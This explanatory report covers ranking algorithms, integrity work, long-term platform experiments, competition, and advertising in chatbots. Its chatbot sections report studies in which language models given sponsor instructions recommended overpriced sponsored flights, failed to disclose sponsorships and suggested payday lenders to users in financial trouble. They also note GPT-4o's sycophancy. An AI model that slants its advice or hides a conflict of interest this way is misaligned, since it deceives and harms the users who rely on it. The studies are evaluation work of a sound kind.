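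The time results for all five rankers together are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone (−0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit), whereas a simple average of the five separate results would be −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12. The other three rankers started about a month later, and the statistical model may have had no suitable control users to compare them with. The headline increase on X seems to describe the two Jigsaw-based rankers better than the full set of five. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about 17%.

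Prosocial Ranking Challenge argues that the benefits would be larger if a platform adopted these rankings, because it could change feeds on phones as well, people who became less polarised would share less divisive material, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. These predictions are reasonable, but the last one could fail as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" did. A ranking that rewards personal stories and respectful language may attract invented stories and polite propaganda. Creators in these experiments had no reason to adapt, because only a tiny fraction of their audience saw the new ranking.

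*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) describes a later registered test designed to capture more of this feedback. It divides about 9,000 users of a Bluesky news feed among nine "worlds", three for each ranking rule. Clicks in one world don't affect the rankings in another. If the same post succeeds in one world and fails in another with the same rule, early luck probably explains the difference. The researchers planned to run the test from June to September 2026. It can show how a rule and its users influence each other, but news outlets publish the same posts to every world.

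### Time is not revenue

Stray and colleagues conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms. The combined estimate is that time spent fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of nearly 5% to almost no change. Time spent is only a rough guide to a company's income, but if revenue fell in proportion, a 2% loss would be about 13 times the 0.15% of revenue that Meta reportedly allowed its advertiser-vetting team to cost it.

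Revenue might not fall in proportion, because a platform can change how many advertisements it shows per minute, and some users are worth more to advertisers than others.

McCrosky, Stalinski and their co-authors (2025) came closer to measuring revenue by counting the advertisements people saw. Their browser extension randomly hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and the posts they wrote were less toxic. On Facebook, daily time fell by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts arouse curiosity, which doesn't mean people are better off for reading them.

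The researchers thought Facebook's algorithm might learn to reduce the amount of toxic content it supplied to these users, because they could no longer interact with the hidden posts. But ProMarket reports that it kept supplying as much as before, even after six weeks without those interactions.

The results of this experiment and the Challenge are consistent for Facebook but differ for X. One possible reason is that hiding posts gives people less to read, while the Challenge's rankers rearranged posts, replaced them or added new ones. A company that wants to reduce toxicity may lose less of the time users spend on its platform if it has something good to show instead.

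### Could platforms improve at no cost?

A choice is on the "Pareto frontier" of two goals if no available alternative would do better on one without doing worse on the other. If every feed were already on the frontier of social benefit and profit, any change that benefited society more would reduce the company's profit. Stray and colleagues argue that this cannot be assumed, because in their results on X, people became less polarised while spending more time there.

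The claim is plausible, because companies struggle to find the best weights even for their own goals. It is also modest, since it requires only that at least one platform could do better.

The researchers measured polarisation for each person rather than each platform, so they cannot tell whether the changes on X were responsible for the reduction. When they left out everyone who had used X in the weeks before the rankers started, the reduction shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. This is consistent with much of the benefit coming from X, but the smaller sample also makes the estimate less certain.

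Extra time on X may not benefit users either. They might have enjoyed the feed more, or had to scroll further to find the posts they wanted. A company would need to know whether users kept coming back for years and what advertisers paid, and it can learn this only from its own long-run tests.

On Facebook, most of the results look like an ordinary trade-off. If Meta wanted the largest estimated fall in polarisation that did not significantly worsen people's experience, it would choose Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic over Add News and lose 0.37 minutes a day per user. If it also refused any estimated loss of time on Facebook, it would be left with Diverse Approval, which had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation of the five.

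## When integrity pays and when it costs a company money

Companies can watch their users for much longer than outside researchers can, and some of their long tests support the optimistic view that integrity pays. On this view, poor content drives people away, but too slowly for an ordinary test to detect. A company that looks far enough ahead would demote such content to protect its own income, without having to rank integrity above revenue.

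YouTube began to demote videos it considered "trashy" or too much like tabloid stories. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group, according to a YouTube source whom Cunningham and colleagues cite from a 2017 book.

Facebook ran the opposite test, taking several quality scores out of the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. The scores with the biggest effect were those that penalised clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

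YouTube's 2012 decision to count watch time as well as clicks followed a similar course. Counting watch time reduces the advantage of misleading titles, which can get people to click on a video but not to keep watching it.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collect more such cases in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. When Facebook began sending people only the most relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but after a year was higher than in the control group. Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant for some users, who put more effort into rephrasing their searches and then gradually came back less often. A company that counted only searches could have mistaken the rephrased searches for greater interest in the product.

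### How long a test has to run

Workshop participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining effect halves each month, a two-week test captures about 28% of the final effect. The loss of clicks or viewing time, by contrast, shows up immediately.

Suppose a demotion cuts viewing by 0.8% at once, but eventually attracts enough extra daily users to add 1%.

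| Time since the change | Immediate loss | Gain so far | Net effect on viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −0.80% | +0.28% | −0.52% |
| One month | −0.80% | +0.50% | −0.30% |
| Three months | −0.80% | +0.88% | +0.08% |
| Six months | −0.80% | +0.98% | +0.18% |

These invented figures roughly match YouTube's experience. A manager would reject the change based on a two-week launch test or on total viewing over the first quarter, which would be about 0.2% lower than without the change. The company would need about seven months to make up the lost viewing.

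Few experiments last that long. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most ran for two weeks or less.

A two-week test is enough for most decisions. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects rarely change direction, and that published research probably exaggerates how often they do because reversals are more interesting. But participants named changes to content quality as one of three exceptions, along with aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests. A company that relies on short tests can therefore make the wrong decision about quality, even though such tests are usually reliable.

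Teams usually stop an experiment if the early results are very bad, so the boldest quality changes may never run long enough for their results to recover. Short tests also include too many heavy users, because people who visit rarely may not open the app during the test.

A company can try to predict the long-run effect from short-run measures, but this also has risks. One workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60. A team could then raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this would not raise the 60-day figure.

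### Advertisements that users learn to ignore

Companies have studied slow effects most carefully in advertising, where they can measure the money directly. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, use a simplified formula, which they describe as analogous to one from Google:

revenue = sessions × (ads shown / session) × (clicks / ad shown) × (price / click)

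Suppose 1,000 sessions have two ads each, users click on 5% of the ads, and a click earns $1. Revenue is $100. If the company shows three ads per session, revenue immediately rises to $150. But if users learn to ignore ads and click on only 4%, and the number of sessions drops by a fifth, revenue falls to $96.

To measure this learning, Google had to separate it from the immediate jump. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One group of browsers gets heavy advertising every day, usually for about three months. Each day, Google also picks a new random group from browsers that normally get the standard amount and gives them heavy advertising for that day only. Both groups get the same advertising that day, so if the first group clicks less, the cause must be the heavier advertising it got on earlier days.

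Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that users became less willing to click on ads after seeing poor ones and more willing after seeing good ones. They measure quality by an ad's relevance and the page it leads to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for how showing an ad affects users' later behaviour. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, and they call the idea that "more ads equals more money" misguided in the long run.

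Other companies' results are less encouraging. LinkedIn varied the minimum gap between ads for about three months, with roughly a million members at each setting. More frequent ads raised revenue but reduced clicks per ad. Clicks per ad then kept falling, but the additional revenue lost was much smaller than the initial gain, so more frequent ads still increased revenue when the researchers reported their results. Most of the effects were still changing then, especially among the least active members, whom short tests tend to miss.

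*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an even larger gain. When a search service raised the average number of ads from one to almost six, revenue per user rose by 43%, while conversions (the purchases or other actions that searches are meant to lead to) fell by only 5%. If revenue per remaining user held steady, the service would have to lose about 30% of its users to cancel out the gain. By comparison, *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found that people who saw intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page gave it up to 6% less traffic, and that the effect continued over sixty days. Losses can keep growing after that. In a test by the music service Pandora, heavier advertising sometimes had more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months.

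Google's result shows that a company can lose revenue by showing too many ads. A patient company will cut back to the most profitable number, but many users would still prefer fewer.

### "Bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, then ranked those posts lower. According to the technology site Input, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, harmful posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company switched to a version that demoted more posts, but each by a smaller amount.

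Two other proposals never launched. One would have told users that they had shared false information, and the other would have demoted "hate bait", posts that seem harmless but attract vicious comments. Some employees believed that Facebook rejected the proposals to protect right-wing publishers and its income. Facebook's Guy Rosen denied this, saying that the first tool didn't work and that people could use the second against a page by flooding its comments.

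It is unclear whether visits would have recovered in a longer test of the stronger demotion, as YouTube's watch time did. One reason for doubt is that Facebook asked about a post's effect on the world rather than on the reader. Someone might enjoy a post that insults people she dislikes, agree that it is bad for the world, and still miss it when it is gone.

### Reels against TikTok

Meta launched Instagram Reels in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In March 2026, the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at both companies. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said that Reels launched without sufficient safeguards. He gave the BBC an internal paper comparing comments on Reels with comments on the main Instagram feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more common on Reels, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common.

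Another former employee said Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while refusing to give safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. Motyl said safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to launch a protective feature, and that the Reels team had an incentive to refuse because toxic posts get more engagement.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal. He said a senior vice-president ended the effort as Meta was losing ground to TikTok, and described the mood as "Where can we get like 2%, 3% revenue for the next quarter?" Ruofan Ding, a former TikTok engineer, noticed more borderline posts as the company updated its algorithm almost weekly to gain market share.

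Meta told the BBC that it is wrong to suggest it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its strict policies and its spending on safety. TikTok called the claims about it "fabricated".

The figures on comments come from a Meta document, but the evidence about motives comes mostly from former employees' memories. The figures also don't show how much a safer Reels would have cost. Meta's staff did know the optimistic argument that integrity pays in the long run. They warned in one internal study that Facebook could "keep feeding users fast-food, but that only works for so long". If Tim's account is right, the company gave more weight to the next quarter's results.

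### Harm that never reaches the retention figures

A longer test can detect harm only if the harm makes people use the service less. For that to happen, the person harmed usually has to be a user, notice the harm, blame the service and have a better alternative.

| Problem | Who is harmed | Is the user likely to leave because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | The user | Yes, once enough titles have disappointed her |
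| Irrelevant search results | The user | Yes, as she loses confidence |
| A scam advertisement | The user | Perhaps, but she may blame only the scammer |
| A false story she likes | The user, and people affected by her beliefs | Rarely, because she doesn't know it is false |
| Abuse of a group she dislikes | Members of that group | No |

YouTube's and Facebook's long tests mostly concern the first row and provide little evidence about the last two. Facebook's two-year result doesn't show that every quality score the company removed had been paying for itself.

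In *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, McQue (2026) reports on court records in which employees warned that minors were appearing in sexual content on the app. Viewers could pay for access, and TikTok would profit. Because the harm fell on the children while viewers got what they paid for, a test of viewer retention would have shown the content to be a success, however long the test ran.

The size of the loss also matters. When McCrosky, Stalinski and their co-authors hid toxic posts, daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. To make up for that, Facebook would have needed almost 10% more users. YouTube and Facebook later recovered from short-run losses of about half a percent, but a full recovery from a 9% loss seems unlikely unless the company has good replacements for the hidden posts.

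### Users who wish the service did not exist

Even users who notice the harm may stay, because quitting while others stay would be worse. Suppose a student's well-being would be 0 if nobody used Instagram. When everyone else uses it, her well-being is −5 if she uses it too and −25 if she quits, because she would miss what her friends were doing. She is 20 points better off staying than quitting by herself, so she would demand a large payment to quit, even though she would be 5 points better off if Instagram did not exist.

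Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap. In experiments with college students and money at stake, they estimated the value of TikTok and Instagram in two ways. The usual measure, like the gain of 20 in the example, takes other people's use as given, and it was positive for both apps. When they also counted the harm an app does to people who don't use it, the estimated value became negative.

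These results come from students and concern whole services, so they do not show which ranking rules or posts make the apps harmful. But they undermine the assumption that dissatisfied people will eventually leave. The student in the example would stay on Instagram even if it made her worse off by another 19 points, as long as life without it stayed as bad.

Competition between apps does not necessarily free her, because a rival is of little use to her until her friends join it too.

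### What happens when rivals do not follow

When users notice that a feed is full of spam, competition encourages a company to clean it up. But when content harms people other than the user, or users can't resist it, competition can discourage the company from removing it. The table shows one company's revenue in a hypothetical contest with a rival in the same position.

| | Rival demotes borderline posts | Rival leaves them up |
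|---|---|---|
| Company demotes them | 100 | 90 |
| Company leaves them up | 108 | 97 |

The company earns more by leaving the posts up, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both leave the posts up and each earns 97, although each would have earned 100 if both had demoted them.

Caring about future revenue can, in principle, give both companies a reason to demote the posts. If each company expected the other to copy it, leaving the posts up would bring in an extra 8 once and then cost 3 in every later period, a net loss by the third of those periods. But each would have to see what the other was demoting, and most companies keep their ranking secret. A newcomer trying to win an audience might not care about later periods. If borderline posts attract people who would otherwise use neither service, both companies could earn more with the posts than without them, and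 then even a lasting agreement to demote them would not be in their interest.

Companies can't easily use experiments to measure how much they would lose to a rival, because most of a test user's friends are outside the experiment. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared one person giving up TikTok with everyone losing it together. The value people placed on other social apps rose more in the second case. So if a demotion made the feed duller for a whole group of friends, they might move to a rival together, even though each would have stayed if only her own feed had changed. An ordinary experiment would miss this loss, and it could also miss a gain if groups of friends moved to the service with the better feed.

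### How much integrity a patient company would choose

A company that judges changes by their long-term effects has a selfish reason to remove what its users come to resent, such as clickbait, spam, irrelevant results and excessive advertising. Removing such content is a substantial part of what the industry calls integrity work, and companies that rely on two-week tests probably do too little of it. Long-term thinking does not give companies the same reason to correct falsehoods that users enjoy or to protect people who are not users, and it does little for users who feel they cannot leave.

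Better long-run tests could even weaken protection against these other harms. Suppose that, over two years, demoting clickbait raises user activity by 0.6%, demoting ad farms raises it by 0.3%, and demoting popular falsehoods lowers it by 0.2%. If a company tests all three together, it will find a gain of 0.7% and keep all three. If it tests each one separately over the same period and cares only about activity, it will stop demoting the falsehoods and gain 0.9%.

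## Chatbots that answer questions and sell advertising

People who get slanted advice seldom find out, so they have little reason to leave the service that gave it. The risk of slanted advice grows when one system both advises people and earns money from advertisers. On a feed or a search page, an advertisement has its own space that a label can mark, but a chatbot can work advertising into its advice, leaving no separate advertisement to label. If a user asks about running shoes and a shoemaker is paying, for example, the chatbot can name that brand first, call it "reliable" and its rival "basic", or leave out the price.

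*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) proposes a system in which advertisers pay to move a chatbot's reply closer to their preferences. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that readers can find it hard to recognise advertisements blended into a chatbot's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October it offered them in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

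### Seven conflicts of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when the company running them has sponsors. They used the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, to identify seven situations in which a sponsor's interests could lead a chatbot to break those norms.

They tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. In most tests the model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its instructions named randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and encouraged it to favour them, without ordering it to. The table shows how often three of the models favoured the sponsor. Each range covers results for richer and poorer users, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

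| Situation | Favouring the sponsor means | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, the sponsored one nearly twice the price | Recommending the sponsored flight | 50% | 28% | 83% |
| User asks to book with another airline | Bringing up the sponsored flight | 81–94% | 56–90% | 100% |
| Chatbot has brought up the sponsored flight | Describing it more favourably | 18–51% | 0–4% | 93–97% |
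| Same | Not disclosing the sponsorship | 81–99% | 95–100% | 35–38% |
| Same | Concealing the price | 0–9% | 0% | 0% |
| User asks for help with a maths problem | Also promoting a sponsored study service | 0% | 25% | 47% |
| User in financial trouble asks for advice | Suggesting a sponsored payday lender | 71% | 0–1% | At least 60% |

The paper is inconsistent about how often Claude brought up the sponsored flight. Elsewhere it gives 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones.

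None of the three models protected users in every situation. Grok promoted sponsors the most but was also the most likely to disclose them. Claude almost never praised the sponsored flight or suggested the lender, but it also almost never told users about the sponsorship. A company that tests its chatbot on one kind of conflict therefore can't assume the chatbot will handle the others well.

In the booking test, 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a company that checked only for false statements would have found nothing wrong.

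The models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. To separate the user's interests from the operator's, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the commission, then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price / user's wealth) + γ × commission

Log-odds express a probability, with zero meaning 50%. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, and β and γ are how much it responds to the user's cost and the operator's income, respectively. Most models responded to the user's cost, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

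*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. The model followed the request to promote sponsors and promoted them less mainly when the user was short of money. It was evidently not calculating how to earn the operator the most money. Even when users could afford only the cheaper flight, models in the original study recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

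Telling a model to put the user first does not reliably work either, and can have the opposite effect. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's best interests, most of them recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

These tests cover a narrow set of cases. The flights differed mainly in price, and the sponsorship came only through written instructions, whereas an operator could also train a model to favour sponsors. Companies have since released newer models. The results show what models do when an operator asks them to promote sponsors, and OpenAI says it does not promote sponsors in ChatGPT's answers.

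### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two OpenAI models from the original study. They also tried adding a request of at most thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to the user's message.

| Request added to the flight question | Sponsored picks, ten open-weight models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
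|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request almost eliminated sponsored picks, but it combined a table with an instruction to choose by price. The request with only the price instruction worked nearly as well on the open-weight models. Someone choosing a laptop or an insurance policy may not be able to state what they want so simply. The model also had only two flights to compare, and it was given both. When a user asks an open question, the chatbot decides which products to compare and could leave out the best one.

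In the payday-loan test, the open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that people in financial distress can't shop around, so only safety training can protect them. They didn't try the added requests in this test, so we don't know whether one would help. Claude's result in the original study suggests that a model can learn to refuse such promotions.

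The exact percentages in both studies are less certain than they look, because a language model graded most of the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three different models grade the same 1,000 flight recommendations, the share of sponsored picks was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader. The table request still cut that share to 2% or less, whichever model graded the replies.

### How OpenAI separates advertisements from answers

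OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before it began selling advertisements. The company promises that advertisements will not influence answers and will always be labelled, and that it will not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It also promises to put user trust and user experience above revenue.

On 21 October 2026, two of OpenAI's engineering leads described the system that is meant to keep the first promise. Search Engine Journal reports that separate models and code produce the answers and choose the advertisements. The advertising side works in five steps:

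1. While ChatGPT writes its answer, another language model, the "orchestrator", reads the conversation and writes search queries. In an example that Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* takes from the post, a user asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand, and the orchestrator searches for shoes suitable for hiking.
2. The system retrieves advertisements whose meaning is close to the queries. It removes those that break its policies, target another place or have no budget left.
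3. It estimates how well each remaining advertisement fits the conversation and how likely the user is to click or buy.
4. An auction chooses the winner and sets the price. An OpenAI executive compared the pricing to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and so has no reason to hide what the slot is worth to it.
5. A final check decides whether the winner suits the conversation. If it does, it appears below the answer with a "sponsored" label and a short introduction that the advertising system has written.

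If the advertisement arrives too late, the user gets the answer without it. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI trains the orchestrator to confirm that an advertisement is useful to the user before considering its value to the advertiser. A more relevant advertisement can also beat one with a higher bid. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gives each factor.

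If this description is accurate, an advertiser can't buy a sentence in an answer, because the choice of advertisement never affects what ChatGPT writes. Unlike the models that Wu and colleagues tested, ChatGPT's answer model would have no list of sponsors in its instructions.

Search Engine Journal points out that this description is OpenAI's own. A little outside evidence supports part of it. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an analysis of ChatGPT's network traffic, found that advertisements reach the user's device in blocks of data separate from the answer's text. Such an analysis can't show what influenced the text.

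### What separate code leaves open

The two systems still belong to one company, which decides which version of the answer model to release. OpenAI might, for example, test one version that settles a question about laptops in two replies and another that takes three because it first offers to compare brands. If an advertisement appears below 30% of replies and earns 4 cents each time, the first version earns 2.4 cents per conversation and the second earns 3.6 cents. Neither version interacts with the advertising code, but managers who considered revenue would favour the second. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent should rule this out, and its head of advertising products, Asad Awan, told AdExchanger that the company does not use advertisements to keep people on ChatGPT longer. Outsiders can't see how the company makes these decisions.

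Training on user approval, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025, could have a similar effect. A user who is excited about buying something may rate encouragement higher than a warning that she doesn't need it. A chatbot that learned from such ratings would suit advertisers even if it received no data about them.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that advertisements in ChatGPT had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them (update in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). That is reasonable evidence that people tolerate labelled advertisements. It is little evidence of whether answers are slanted, because users would keep trusting answers if they hadn't noticed the slant. Trust measures could even discourage disclosure. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an experiment in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for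 made them trust the chatbot less.

Advertising can also shape the service through product design. OpenAI's first advertisements appeared only below answers. In September 2026 the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by a business, as described in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that the business chooses the information the agent uses. A label can tell the user that she has entered a sponsored chat, but she is then talking only to a seller's representative, just after getting advice that OpenAI describes as independent.

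The separation between answers and advertisements would be hardest to keep in an assistant that shops for its users. OpenAI's "dots" makes suggestions without being asked and can buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI is concentrating on the assistant before considering advertisements in it, and that it doesn't use information from dots to target advertisements elsewhere. If dots simply orders a pair of shoes, there is no answer to put an advertisement below, so a sponsor could gain only by influencing which shoes dots considers or buys.

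OpenAI will also be under growing pressure to earn more from each user. Advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and AdExchanger reports a goal of $100 billion by 2030. Based on the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in October, that would be an increase from about 83 cents to $83 per user per year. OpenAI executive Samantha Jacobson said the company would protect trust even at the expense of revenue, a promise that will be hardest to keep when a large amount of money is at stake. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* points out that Facebook's privacy promises did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

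### No advertisements, or advertisements inside the answer

Anthropic shows no advertisements in its chatbot, Claude, and has made this a selling point. Its 2026 Super Bowl commercials showed a fitness trainer and a therapist interrupting their advice to promote products. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. Refusing advertisements may therefore attract customers, although funny Super Bowl commercials would probably have increased downloads anyway.

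The owner of a chatbot without advertisements still has reasons to keep people subscribing. Anthropic's policy for its own app also doesn't stop another business from building a sponsored assistant on a Claude model. Wu and colleagues imitated such an assistant in a booking test. When Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight, it omitted the sponsorship at least 95% of the time. The researchers argue that the public should hold the websites that run chatbots responsible, as well as the companies that develop the models.

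Other researchers would put advertisements inside answers but keep them recognisable. In Xu and colleagues' design, the chatbot first writes an answer without advertisements, and an auction then inserts finished, labelled advertisements between its paragraphs. Because the wording is fixed in advance, the company can screen it for false claims. Advertisers bid on broad topics and never see the user's question. The system estimates the value of each position as:

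value = sum over topics of (bid for the topic × probability that the topic fits that position)

For example, an airline might bid $2 for the topic of flights. If that topic has a 70% chance of fitting a position in the transport section of a travel plan, the advertisement is worth $1.40 there. In the restaurant section, where the chance is 10%, it is worth $0.20.

The auction aims to maximise "social welfare", which Xu and colleagues define as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. Readers benefit only indirectly, through better-matched advertisements. A company could account for readers' interests by subtracting, say, 50 cents for the annoyance each advertisement causes. The airline would then appear in the transport section but not the restaurant section, unless it raised its bid above $5.

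Ordinary capability tests might not reveal the harm from blending advertisements into a chatbot's replies, which can steer people towards a sponsor. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling chatbots to include advertisements in their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

### Who gains when advertising pays for a chatbot

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it funds the service for people who can't or won't subscribe. Xu and colleagues cite more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so roughly one user in eighteen paid.

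Ji, Xu and Feng examine this argument by modelling a single company that chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising. Without advertising, the company may give no useful service to some people who would pay something for it. This is because a better cheap plan would tempt premium customers to switch to it, and the company would have to lower its premium price to keep them.

Suppose people's willingness to pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Improving the service for someone at 0.4 brings in 0.4 but reduces what the company can charge people who value quality more by 0.6. The company would lose 0.2 overall, so it offers nothing to this person or anyone else below 0.5. If improving this person's service also brought in 0.3 of advertising revenue, the company would gain 0.1 before computing costs and might offer it.

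In the model, advertising makes the middle plans worse. Premium subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Some people on fully ad-supported plans gain, but those on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off than they would be under subscriptions alone.

ChatGPT has a similar range of plans. Its free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan carry advertisements, while Plus and the more expensive plans do not. OpenAI has also let free users turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages. But ChatGPT had a free plan before it had advertisements, so basic access did not require them. They bring in about 83 cents per user per year, which can't yet have paid for much additional service. The argument depends mostly on future revenue and on how much of it OpenAI spends on free users.

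The model also assumes that people choose a plan knowing how much advertising reduces its value to them. This is plausible for visible advertisements, but someone who can't detect slanted advice will overestimate what a free plan is worth.

Ji and colleagues find that consumers can do best with a moderate limit on advertising, because a complete ban removes money that pays for the service, while unlimited advertising makes it worse. Such a limit would be easiest to enforce for labelled advertisements, which an outsider can count. A company could stay within the limit and still let sponsors influence the wording of its answers.

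## Laws, audits and ownership that can hold a company to its objective

A company can rewrite its value function whenever it likes. Facebook gave reliable publishers more weight after the 2020 US election but never planned to keep the change. OpenAI could easily drop its promises about advertising. A better objective will last only if something makes it hard to abandon, such as rules inside the company, public scrutiny, the law, or an owner who doesn't need the money.

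### Who approves a launch

Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who do integrity work, explains why the results of that work tend to disappear. Each team has its own metrics, but the company judges every team's experiments by a shared set of top metrics, which mostly measure growth and engagement. Teams adjust one setting after another and keep whatever raises those metrics. An integrity team's changes usually lower them a little. Other teams can then easily raise them again by undoing the integrity team's work, often without knowing it.

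Suppose an integrity team cuts views of hostile posts from 100 to 92, which also reduces time spent by 0.4%. Over the next year, four other teams each launch a change that regains 0.1% of time spent and adds 2 views of hostile posts. All four changes pass the company's guardrail, which blocks any launch that raises these views by more than 3%. Views of hostile posts are then back at 100, although nobody decided to reverse the integrity team's work.

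Executives could prevent this by measuring the limit from a fixed starting point. If hostile views were limited to 3% above 92, the second launch would exceed the limit. But the executives who set the limit are also responsible for revenue, and Meta's reported revenue guardrail suggests they may choose to protect revenue instead.

Massachi's argument assumes that growth teams have already tuned the product well, but the long tests at YouTube and Facebook found cases where better quality eventually raised use. A more basic weakness of internal rules is that executives can repeal them. In December 2020, Facebook broke up its civic-integrity team and moved the staff to other teams. The company presented this as a way to spread the team's work, but Frances Haugen, a team member who later leaked internal documents, saw it as a retreat.

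### Year-long tests that outsiders can check

Executives would find it harder to reverse such work quietly if they had to publish the results. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that would require publication. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, convened the sixteen experts who wrote it, including Arvind Narayanan and Jonathan Stray.

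Under their proposal, every platform would always have a holdout group that gets no design changes for at least 12 months. The platform would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them. In the example above, a holdout group formed just after the integrity team's launch would still see 92 hostile views a year later, while everyone else would see 100.

Platforms would also have to publish:

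- the data that the ranking uses and the weight of each term in the formula
- how they measure long-term value to users
- the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the recommender

The metrics a company sets for its teams matter because companies often tie pay and recognition to a few measurable results. Moehring and colleagues would find it alarming if a team's metrics covered only engagement. They acknowledge that a company could easily publish one set of metrics and use another for its staff, so they want auditors to check the metrics too.

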